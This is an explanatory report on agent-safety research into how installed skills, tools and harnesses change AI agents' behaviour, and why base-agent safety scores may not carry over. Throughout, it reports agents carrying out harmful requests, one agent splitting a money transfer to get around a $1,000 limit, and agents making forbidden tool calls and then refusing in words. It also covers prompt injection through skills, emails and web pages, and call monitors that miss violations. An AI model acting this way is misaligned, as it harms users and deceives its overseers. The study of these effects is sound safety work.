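*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests contextual safety in enterprise agents, includes scores for some of the autumn's larger models. At the last of its three levels, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.990 for safety, Gemini 4 scored 0.965 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.955. These scores are encouraging about the models' ability to judge what a situation permits, which is where the earlier models did worst with skills. But rankings on one agent-safety benchmark have poorly predicted rankings on another, so the scores are only weak evidence of how the same models would handle a risky skill.

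## How installed skills change the response to harmful requests

So far the danger has come from the skill, and the user has wanted something harmless. Suppose instead that the office manager wants to bill clients who owe nothing, and the assistant has an ordinary, well-written skill for preparing invoices. The skill could make the fraud more likely in two ways. The assistant may already have been willing to produce false invoices but kept calling the tools in the wrong order, which the skill corrects. Or it may always have been able to produce them but tended to refuse, and the skill's routine instructions make it less likely to refuse.

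When an assistant complies with more harmful requests after a skill is installed, an evaluator needs to know whether the skill added ability or weakened refusal. If it added ability, the assistant was already unsafe, and a test without skills missed this because the assistant couldn't carry out the requests. If it weakened refusal, the skill made a cautious assistant less cautious.

### The same requests with and without harmless skills

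Zhang and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of an agent microwaving a cellphone, took harmful requests from three benchmarks: 101 from AgentHarm (such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment), 65 from LPS-Bench (computer work through MCP tools) and 150 from SafeAgentBench (household tasks in a simulator). Each had a harmless counterpart. They gave every request to five models, once without skills and once with three skills that software picked for their similarity to the request.

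The skills came from successful runs on harmless tasks. A language model turned each run into a short guide with a title, a note on when to use it, two to six steps and a final check. The researchers kept harmful requests and their outcomes out of this process.

The unsafe action rate, which counts runs with at least one executed violation, rose for every model on every benchmark:

| Model | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench | SafeAgentBench |
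|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 22.8% → 30.7% | 53.8% → 66.2% | 71.3% → 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.4% → 13.5% | 26.6% → 36.9% | 25.0% → 46.0% |
| Mistral-24B | 23.8% → 27.7% | 47.7% → 64.1% | 46.3% → 64.7% |
| Nemotron-30B | 17.2% → 26.1% | 65.5% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.5% → 56.4% | 53.8% → 58.5% | 66.7% → 82.0% |

On average, the rate rose by 10.3 percentage points, from 43.1% to 53.4%. Accuracy on the harmless tasks rose by the same amount, from 53.7% to 64.0%. The share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful goal rose by 6.1 points.

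Zhang and colleagues also compared the outcomes of individual requests with and without skills. With skills, 50 of the 151 safe runs became unsafe, and 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. These counts add up to one model's 316 requests and match Qwen3-30B's rates exactly, so they don't describe all five models.

Skills written by experts had a similar effect, raising accuracy by 8.7 points and the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points. A mixture of expert-written skills and skills from past runs raised them by 11.4 and 13.0 points. The problem therefore isn't limited to guides that a language model has distilled from logs.

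Revising skills to work better on harmless tasks also made the agents less safe. On AgentHarm and SafeAgentBench, the researchers revised each model's skills over 100 rounds, keeping a change only if it helped on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points, the unsafe action rate by 4.9 and completed harm by 5.4. Every model had a higher unsafe action rate with the revised skills than with its first set. A developer who improves an invoicing skill in response to honest users' complaints may be unknowingly making agents less safe in the same way.

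### What in the skill has this effect

A longer prompt might itself change an agent's behavior, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the relevant skills with other text. The average unsafe action rate was 43.1% without any skills and 53.4% with relevant skills. Skills drawn at random from the same collection made almost no difference on average, with a rate of 43.4%, while unrelated descriptive text of the same length gave a rate of 39.1%.

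That average combines opposite effects on different benchmarks. Random skills raised the rate from about 55% to 63% on SafeAgentBench but lowered it from about 25% to 19% on AgentHarm. SafeAgentBench's household skills tend to resemble one another (find the object, then do something to it), so a random one may still be useful. AgentHarm's office and internet tasks are varied, so a random skill is probably just a distraction.

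Further tests on Qwen3-30B removed parts of the skills, replaced them with the records of the runs they came from, or added a check on the agent's tool calls. The table gives the unsafe action rates.

| What the agent had | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 22.8% | 53.8% | 71.3% |
| Full skills | 30.7% | 66.2% | 86.7% |
| Skills without their steps | 16.8% | 58.5% | 67.3% |
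| Only the steps | 35.6% | 64.6% | 78.7% |
| Records of the original runs | 24.8% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| No skills, calls checked | 6.9% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Full skills, calls checked | 6.9% | 20.0% | 44.0% |

The steps in the skills seem to cause most of the harm. With the steps removed, the skills made the agent no more dangerous than it was without any skills, except on LPS-Bench. The raw records contained the same experience as the skills but had much less effect, so rewriting a log as instructions also adds to the harm. The researchers didn't equalize the lengths of these versions, and rewriting changes the wording and structure as well as the length, so the comparison can't show which of these changes is responsible.

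The check in the last two rows is a second language model that reads the request, up to 20 recent steps and each proposed tool call, but not the skill. If it rejects a call, the call doesn't run and the task ends. With this check in place, adding skills raised the unsafe action rate by 5.3 points on SafeAgentBench and 3.1 on LPS-Bench, and didn't change it on AgentHarm. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 2.7 to 7.7 points but stayed above that of an agent with neither skills nor a check.

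The unsafe action rate leaves out blocked calls, so these scores are weak evidence of how cautious the model itself is. The check also missed many violations on SafeAgentBench, where 44% of runs remained unsafe.

### How much could be noise

Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs or confidence intervals, so some of the 50 newly unsafe runs might also have been unsafe on a second attempt without any skills.

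*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran each combination of task and harness four times. Agents were compromised in 46.0% of single runs, but 55.0% of combinations had at least one compromise in four runs. So about a sixth of the combinations that look safe on one run are compromised on at least one of the other three.

Noise of this kind should produce changes in both directions, though. If the skills had no effect, about as many of Qwen3-30B's runs should have changed from unsafe to safe as from safe to unsafe. A split as uneven as 50 to 11 would then occur by chance less than once in a million times, assuming the requests are independent. Because ordinary variation may account for 11 or more of the 50 changes, the net change of 39 runs, or 12 percentage points, is a better estimate of the skills' effect than the 50.

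Smaller comparisons are less certain. On AgentHarm alone, 14 of Qwen3-30B's runs became unsafe and six became safe, a split that chance could produce (p ≈ 0.12). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run scores on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points for the same agent, and five of the 15 increases in Zhang and colleagues' results are smaller than 6 points. Nemotron-30B's 1.2-point rise on LPS-Bench is therefore too small to show an effect by itself. But all 15 changes were increases, which would be very unlikely if the skills had no effect, even allowing for the models having faced the same requests.

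### Added ability or lost caution

AgentHarm can help distinguish the two. It scores task completion and refusal separately, and records a refusal at any point in the run (*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, 2026). If skills raised completion but left refusals unchanged, that would suggest added ability. Zhang and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so their results allow only a rough estimate.

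With skills installed, accuracy on harmless tasks rose by about a fifth, from 53.7% to 64.0%, and completed harm rose from 25.3% to 31.4%. If skills improved ability equally on harmless and harmful tasks, the gain in ability alone would have raised completed harm to 30.2%. On this estimate, ability explains about 4.9 points of the 6.1-point rise, and lost caution explains the rest.

Across the 15 pairings of model and benchmark, larger gains on harmless tasks tended to accompany smaller increases in unsafe actions, with a correlation of about −0.60. This doesn't fit well with ability being the main cause, since we would then expect the opposite pattern. Nemotron-30B gained 23.7 points of accuracy on LPS-Bench while its unsafe action rate barely changed. GPT-5.4-nano gained only 2.7 points on SafeAgentBench, but its unsafe action rate rose by 15.3. The average gain on harmless tasks and the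 average increase in unsafe actions are both 10.3, but this is a coincidence that makes usefulness and danger look more closely linked than they are.

One reason may be that unsafe actions often require little ability. Without installed skills, Nemotron-30B completed 15.4% of the harmless LPS-Bench tasks but acted unsafely on 65.5% of the harmful ones.

An earlier study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at the causes by giving agents notes from their own past work on harmless tasks. These notes worked much as skills do, although no third party wrote them. All seven models, from 2025 or earlier, became less safe on all three benchmarks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of harmful behavior rose from 17% to 23% on a set of web-browsing requests. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions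 of the same length, the rates stayed close to their original levels.

Zhao and colleagues then read the runs that had turned unsafe and assigned each a main cause. In some, the notes had mainly shown the agent how to format its output, which clearly added ability because the agent could now complete a task it had previously failed. These made up 0% to 17% of cases on the web-browsing benchmark, depending on the model, and 18% to 39% on SafeAgentBench. In the rest, the agent had followed a procedure from its notes, either a generic one or one that was harmless before but dangerous here. The researchers take these cases as evidence that the agent had become more inclined to act, but a procedure can also add ability, so both mechanisms could be involved.

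Their last experiment is better evidence that caution itself can change. When they added notes from harmful tasks that an agent had refused, unsafe behavior rose less, probably not because the notes made the agent less capable. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started refusing those too.

Tools can weaken refusal even without a skill. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models AgentHarm's harmful requests in several settings. A system prompt encouraging the model to behave as an agent made little difference. When the model could also see the relevant tools, refusals fell by 9 to 55 percentage points, even though its instructions were to answer in ordinary conversation. When the researchers told it to use the tools, refusals were 16 to 84 points below the starting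 level. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, went from refusing 94% of requests to 10%.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the internal activity of models with tools still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful than it did without tools before the models refused. They didn't test skills, but the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study had tools in both conditions, so the tools may have already made them somewhat less cautious before they read any skills.

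Harmless skills probably act through both mechanisms. Relevance and explicit steps matter, which suggests that the skills add ability, but accuracy gains correspond poorly to unsafe actions, which suggests that ability isn't the whole explanation. Without refusal rates, no one can reliably estimate how much each mechanism contributes.

### Skills that advertise a prohibited use

The manager might instead install a skill that openly offers to fake invoices. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looked for such skills in March 2026 among 98,440 on two registries, ClawHub and Skills.Rest. They used GPT-5.4-Mini to score each skill's name, description and section headings against a list of uses that Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit or restrict.

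It flagged 4,858 skills, or 4.93%. The rate was 8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on Skills.Rest. Of the flagged skills, 3,175 fell under prohibited uses, such as cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations. The other 1,683 offered help in areas such as medicine or finance without the human review and disclosure of AI use that the policies require. The 4.93% figure therefore overstates the share of skills that are criminal tools. For example, one of the 1,683 calculates the risk of death for intensive-care patients, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as professionally written and not malicious in intent.

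The count is also approximate. In a hand-checked sample, about a quarter of the skills above the cutoff were not harmful. Nobody checked skills with scores below 0.50, so the number of harmful ones the audit missed is unknown. People do use the flagged skills, at least on ClawHub, where their median download count was 261, compared with 229 for the rest.

Jiang and colleagues built the benchmark from 200 harmful skills, ten in each of 20 categories. They took 138 from the registries and wrote the other 62, mostly for categories rare there, such as weapons and election interference. They removed all scripts and staged a conversation in which the agent had already opened the skill. The agent then had to produce a plan or an answer, without carrying anything out.

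The table gives refusal rates for the 130 skills with prohibited uses. In the last column, the user asked for a plan to carry out the skill's intended purpose but did not state a harmful task.

| Model | Harmful task, no skill | Harmful task, with skill | Plan for the skill, no task stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% | 99% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 72% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 81% | 13% |
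| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 26% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74% | 45% | 0% |

The average refusal rate fell from 91% without the skill to 65% with it, and to 15% when the user stated no task. In half of the model-skill pairings, the model planned how to use the skill when asked in general terms but refused once the user spelled out the harm. The opposite happened in 0.13% of pairings. The models could evidently recognize the harm in many of these skills, but reading a skill and planning its use didn't prompt them to refuse.

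These results mostly suggest that the skill made the models refuse less often. A judge model also scored how harmful each response was, from 0 to 1, with refusals counting as 0. The average for prohibited uses rose from 0.08 without the skill to 0.34 with it. Among responses that weren't refusals, the average works out to around 0.9 or higher in both conditions, so the scale had little room to show whether the skill made those answers more harmful. A test of real actions might have found that the skills also made the models more capable of causing harm.

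For the restricted professional uses, models almost never refused in any condition, but the skill reduced the share of responses recommending that a qualified person review the result from 30% to 16%. The models were able to add this recommendation, since they did so at least 94% of the time when explicitly asked.

Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. No condition included a harmless skill, so the results can't separate the effect of the harmful text from the effect of opening any skill. GPT-5.4-Mini flagged the skills, drafted the tasks and judged the answers, but it was also one of the six models tested, and it had the best scores. People reviewed the tasks and checked 99 of the judgments, and they agreed with the judge about refusals in 92% of them.

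### Whether stronger models behave the same way

Zhang and colleagues tested small models, four open ones with 20 to 30 billion parameters and the nano version of GPT-5.4. A stronger model might gain less from a skill because it already knows how to do the task. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) notes that skills raise success rates by an average of 16.2 points across many fields, but finds almost no benefit for an agent in hacking competitions, where precise feedback from the agent's tools corrected its mistakes without a skill. Skills also weaken refusal less in models that refuse more firmly. In HarmfulSkillBench, GPT-5.4-Mini refused nearly every explicit request for a prohibited use with or without the skill, while the skill lowered the much older GPT-4o's refusal rate from 84% to 26%.

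In Zhao and colleagues' study, notes from harmless work made even a capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic's mid-sized model in late 2025), behave harmfully more often. It started with the lowest rate of harmful behavior on the web-browsing requests, but the notes raised that rate. On SafeAgentBench, its rate rose from 30% to 39%.

Firm refusal also depends on noticing that a request is harmful. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone-operating agents with no installed skills and found that commercial models reacted mainly to open abuse. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks. Agents refused more often once a task was under way, but most commercial models rarely reacted to harmful tasks that looked like ordinary errands.

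A request for false invoices looks much like an ordinary task. If a strong model doesn't recognize the fraud, a skill has no refusal to weaken, and any ability it adds makes the invoices better. If the model does recognize the fraud, GPT-5.4-Mini's results suggest that it can still refuse, even with a skill written for the purpose. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested a developer's largest current model, so the 10.3-point increase shouldn't be used as an estimate for one.

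## Whether safety results carry over from a base agent

In the earlier example, the base agent refused to send out confidential files in 99% of test runs. To rely on that figure after adding the bookkeeping server and the reminder skill, the office manager has to accept five premises:

1. The base score reflects a stable disposition of the model and not a quirk of the test.
2. The text that tools and skills add to the model's context doesn't alter that disposition.
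3. The actions that new tools make possible create no temptation that the test lacked.
4. The harness passes the model the same task that it passed in the test.
5. Parts that are safe alone are safe together.

If one of these is false, the agent may still refuse in 99 of 100 runs, but the developer's test is no longer a good reason to expect that rate.

### Level and ranking

A safety result can carry over in level or in ranking. The level carries over if an agent that acts unsafely in 1% of runs without third-party tools also does so in about 1% of runs with them installed. The ranking carries over if the safer of two base agents is still safer after both get the same tools.

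Suppose agent A acts unsafely in 2% of base runs and agent B in 6%, and the manager's tools raise these rates to 12% and 30%. The base results would badly underestimate A's rate but still correctly identify A as the safer agent. The text that tools add can make both agents less safe without changing their order, unless it raises A's rate by at least 4 percentage points more than B's. A ranking is enough for a firm choosing between two models, but the manager needs to know the actual rate to decide whether the assistant should have access to payroll at all.

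In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five models in a harness called OpenClaw and placed malicious instructions in skills, emails or web pages. The models ranked in the same order for each channel, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the safest and GPT-5.1 the most vulnerable. But Sonnet 4.6 completed the harmful action in 20% of cases when the instructions were on a web page and in 55% when they were in a skill. A developer who tested only web pages would have ranked the models correctly but understated Sonnet 4.6's risk from skills by almost two-thirds.

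### A stable disposition

As with poisoned tools, a low unsafe action rate may mean only that the agent can't do much. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested six models from early 2026 on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and storage services. They designed 24 of the tasks to draw out unsafe actions. In OpenClaw without skills, the unsafe action rate was 0% for five of the models and 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But no model completed more than 2% of these tasks safely, and between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps, because the agents didn't know how to use the services.

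The researchers then added skills that explained the services, along with a prompt containing general working and safety rules. Unsafe action rates rose to between 7% and 23%, and safe completion rates to between 26% and 50%. The base scores did not predict these rates or how the models ranked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the worst base score, was now the second safest of the six.

GPT-5.4 in Codex was an exception. The base agent already succeeded in 30% of ordinary tasks. The skills and the extra prompt raised this to 59%, while its unsafe action rate stayed at 10%. This is only one pairing, and the added safety rules may have offset some harm from the skills. Still, it makes sense that a base agent's safety score is more informative when the agent is capable of misbehaving.

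A capable model's score can also depend on the form of the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions about bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The models answered directly and through three simple harnesses, producing 60,112 scored answers. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

In a side experiment, Gringras asked five of the models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 percentage points on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy. It also changed the ranking on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 did best with options and Claude Opus 4.6 did best without them. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others, so part of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

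Gringras also estimated how well the models' average scores would hold up with other benchmarks and other harnesses. The measure is a generalizability coefficient:

G = lasting differences between models ÷ (lasting differences between models + differences that depend on the benchmarks and harnesses chosen)

G is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between models rather than from the choice of benchmarks and harnesses. If G is 1, a model that scores higher than another would still do so on different benchmarks and harnesses. If G is 0, the averages don't show which model is safer in general. The estimate was 0.251, so about a quarter of the variance reflected lasting differences. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the averages could be useless or very reliable.

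The interval is so wide largely because the calculation included only five models (Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy scores). The estimate also rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0.00 when the records that Gringras excluded for errors are included. Most of the instability came from differences in the models' relative positions across benchmarks, and less came from changing the harness.

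We therefore can't safely assume the first premise for a single overall score. Gringras's data are consistent with models having a stable disposition, but they don't show that an average over four benchmarks measures it. Wei and colleagues' five models stayed in the same order, which suggests that narrower scores may be steadier.

### Added text

Poisoned tool descriptions can redirect an agent, and even well-meant skills can make it more likely to carry out harmful requests. Ordinary instructions can also have large effects.

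In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, mostly from late 2025, requests for sensitive data that the models weren't supposed to open. The researchers varied only the end of the system prompt, adding an instruction to check that each request was authorized, encouragement to use tools freely, or nothing. Across the three versions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and by 57 for the most affected. A harmless skill might contain similar encouragement to use tools, and some harnesses put skill summaries in the system prompt.

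Text meant to make a model safer can also lower its score. In another experiment, Gringras ran 300 bias questions through chains of four model calls that differed only in their review instructions. Mild instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Instructions to look hard for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss was on questions that the accompanying passage did answer, because the models more often replied that it didn't. Only GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 traded places in the ranking.

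Li and colleagues tested skills and the general prompt separately on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The unsafe action rate was 1% with neither, 21% with the skills alone and 13% with both. Much of the increase from 1% to 21% must reflect greater ability, since the base agent got little done, but the general prompt seems to have offset part of that increase.

The general prompt's safety rules also caused an error in one task. Sonnet 4.6 found a notice in a legal document forbidding changes to contracts until the clients had been notified. It wrongly treated the notice as one of the planted instructions the rules warned about, and changed all five contracts.

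The second premise is therefore false as a general rule. It may nearly hold for particular models, such as the Anthropic ones that resisted almost all poisoned tools, but an evaluator has to measure this with the added text in place.

### New actions

Yu and colleagues, whose money-transfer tests came up earlier, asked whether a model that follows a rule in conversation still does so when it has the means to break it. They tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The rules set a limit of $1,000 per transfer and banned splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received the same prompts without tools, with tools that allowed violations, and with tools that blocked them, for a total of 1,500 runs.

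The table shows how often each model broke the rules, or tried to, when it had tools. The last column shows how often Mistral 7B's written answers broke the rules when it had no tools. Llama 3.1's written answers never broke the rules.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | None reported |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | None reported |
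| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Presented as an emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the model was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, it refused because of the limit, but when it had tools it sent $1,000 twice.

The text-only model couldn't transfer money, so the researchers could judge only what it wrote. The large increase could reflect either a greater willingness to break the rules or the new ability to do so, and the comparison can't distinguish them. The paper's abstract also says both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral 7B did not. For emergencies, Mistral 7B's rate was the same with and without tools.

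The gap between Llama 3.1's attempted violations (82%) and executed ones (41%) on requests that needed arithmetic may come from the experimental design. Yu and colleagues conclude that guardrails hid nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions, but the first figure comes from runs in which the tools blocked violations and the second from runs in which they didn't. The second figure is exactly half of the first, as the design alone would produce if Llama 3.1 attempted violations equally often in both conditions and the researchers divided the completed ones by all 100 runs.

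*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, supports the main finding and adds evidence about ranking. It tested five small or older open models on matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. When a model had tools, it made an unsafe tool call on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. The requests with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed as well as the model's access to tools.

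Across the five models, the ranking by refusals in chat was essentially unrelated to the ranking by unsafe calls with tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, the second-highest share, but made unsafe calls on 54% of them when it had tools, the highest share. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, 11%, but only because it seldom used a tool. Every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

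Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found that a signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five when the models had tools. Restoring the signal prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. A weaker tendency to refuse therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

A model that refuses in words may still take the action in the same run. Even with the system prompt that urged caution, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which a model made the forbidden call and then refused in its final answer.

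All three studies concern what changes when a chat model becomes able to act, but a base agent can already act. The office assistant could send email before the manager installed anything. The results are good evidence against using chat tests to predict how an agent will behave, but they don't show that an agent gets worse with each added tool. The third premise is most doubtful when a new tool allows a kind of harm that the base test couldn't include, such as paying a false bill. It is more plausible when the tool duplicates an ability the agent already had.

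### The task that reaches the model

Installing a tool usually doesn't change the harness. The fourth premise matters when a developer tests a model in one harness and the user runs it in another, or when a skill makes the agent split its work across several model calls.

Gringras's main experiment compared direct prompting with three harnesses. The first let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second used another call to the same model to criticize the answer, which the model could then revise. The third, called map-reduce, broke each question into parts, answered them in separate calls, and combined the answers. The table gives the share of safe answers.

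| Model | Direct | Steps and tools | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| All answers | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 68.6% |

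On average, the first two harnesses were within 2 points of direct prompting, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating them as equivalent. Map-reduce was 7.3 points worse, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but map-reduce is still 5.6 points worse when that model is excluded.

These averages can hide opposite changes in individual models. On sycophancy, map-reduce raised the average share of safe answers by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's share fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

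A model's score can also carry over even when its rank doesn't. Llama 4's overall score barely changed under map-reduce, but it rose from last place to third because other models' scores fell. For the five models with complete scores, the rank correlation with direct prompting works out to 0.9 for the first harness and 0.3 for map-reduce, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both figures are rough because they are based on only five models.

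Map-reduce broke the fourth premise because the calls that worked on the parts rarely received the answer options, even though most of the questions were multiple choice. Gringras traced a sample of runs and found options in only 8 of 423 such calls, although some of the questions had no options. On 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none of it for Llama 4.

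Gringras's results can't show how an agent behaves with third-party tools, because the experiment didn't include any. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's text, and the model used them in only about a quarter of the runs where they were available. None of them could send a file or spend money, and the benchmarks scored answers, not actions. This probably explains much of the contrast with Yu and colleagues, in whose experiment the agent broke the rule by using the tool. The manager can conclude from Gringras's results that a harness alone may change a model's score, but not that the bookkeeping server is harmless.

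Tests of complete agents suggest that changing the harness often has little effect on safety but sometimes has a large one. In OpenSkillRisk, Liu and colleagues ran two models with risky skills in both Codex and Claude Code. DeepSeek V3.2 acted unsafely in 33.5% of tasks in Codex and 30.0% in Claude Code, a difference of nine runs out of 263 that could easily be chance. GLM 5.1's rates were 18.6% and 20.9%, and most of that gap came from crashed runs. GLM 5.1 was clearly safer in both harnesses, but this is only mild evidence that the ranking carries over, since two models have only two possible orders.

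Wei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses and found attack success rates of 40.0%, 45.8% and 48.6%. They conclude that safety is a property of the model and harness together. That may well be right, but with at most 120 cases per harness, a gap of 8.6 points is weak evidence for it. They ran no other model in all three harnesses, so we can't tell from the results whether models would rank the same in each.

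Li and colleagues found that, with skills but no general prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 18% of runs in OpenClaw and 48% in Gemini CLI. They attribute the gap to the harnesses' default permissions, since OpenClaw blocks most commands and Gemini CLI allows them. They also compared three models in OpenClaw and in either Claude Code or Codex, with skills and the general prompt. Each model's unsafe rate differed by at most 3 percentage points between the two harnesses.

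A harness can also change how a model responds to the same text. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 OpenClaw runs after the simulated services returned a warning that authentication was off, but in Codex it continued after the same warning. Its unsafe action rate in OpenClaw was therefore low (7%) partly because it stopped working in those runs.

The fourth premise holds for only some harnesses, but it is the easiest of the five to check, because an evaluator can see in the logs what reached the model. Even when the whole task reaches the model, looser permissions can let the same model do more harm.

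### Safe parts together

The reminder letter that revealed the manager's private notes was one case in which parts that are safe separately did harm together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which one skill can read files and another can send data over the internet. A scanner using a single rule can approve each skill separately but flag the pair, because an agent with both could leak a file.

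An agent won't necessarily use the capabilities its skills give it. In one control test, the model complied most often, in 17 of 18 runs, when it had no skills installed. Its disposition seems to have mattered more than which pair of skills it had. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) adds that skills that look harmless alone can cause harm in combination, even when the user's request is innocent.

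Combining services may also add risk. Li and colleagues found that unsafe actions were 10.4 percentage points more common in tasks that used several services than in tasks that used one, and the rate was higher for tasks with several services in 30 of their 33 test conditions. But those tasks were also harder, so combining services may not have caused the increase.

The fifth premise, that safety results carry over from a base agent, does not hold in general. Evaluators can't solve this by testing every combination of installed skills, because there are too many. Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each update to a skill means testing its combinations again.

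## What developers and registries test before release

Nobody can test every combination of tools, so a firm choosing an agent depends on tests others have already run. Developers publish theirs in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Registries and security researchers scan the tools and skills. These efforts barely overlap, because developers mostly test agents without third-party skills installed, while scanners examine the skills on their own.

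### What the system cards cover

Anthropic introduced its latest models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, and OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also covers. Mowshowitz's list of OpenAI's main findings for GPT-6.2, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), doesn't include prompt injection, but it does include more signs of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) than in GPT-6 Astra.

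The September system cards for these models' immediate predecessors show what such tests involve. The table compares the prompt-injection tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 with the internal test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra, internal test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools | Tools for coding, computer use, browsing and other tasks, with no list of individual tools | Not stated |
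| Third-party tools or skills | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Where the malicious text was | In content the agent reads during a task | In "third-party content" |
| Safeguards outside the model | Misuse filters on; most results given with and without extra protection against injection | Not stated |

Neither company mentions a malicious tool description or skill in its account of these tests. Anthropic's example of an injection is an instruction hidden in an email that an agent reads while summarizing an inbox.

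Anthropic's extra protection consists mainly of probes that inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used a stronger setting, auto mode, which also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The next table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1.

| Test | Scenarios and attempts | Without extra protection | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
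| Gray Swan benchmark of fixed attacks | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, original automated attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use through the screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use in Claude Cowork | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

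Most of this spread comes from differences in the attacks and the setting. Gray Swan, a security company, collected the fixed attacks in public competitions. For the coding tests, it trained automated attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for scoring. Real attackers usually can't do this, so Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test. With the probes on, that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

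It isn't always clear which model a score describes. When Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity or biology block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. In the first coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none were among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The 9.26% is therefore a fair score for the product but measures very little about the new model. The 369 requests also don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the rest, because the filters had removed the ones that looked most like hacking.

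OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476. But OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test the model, and an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. The 0.21% failure rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.1% because the attacks were different.

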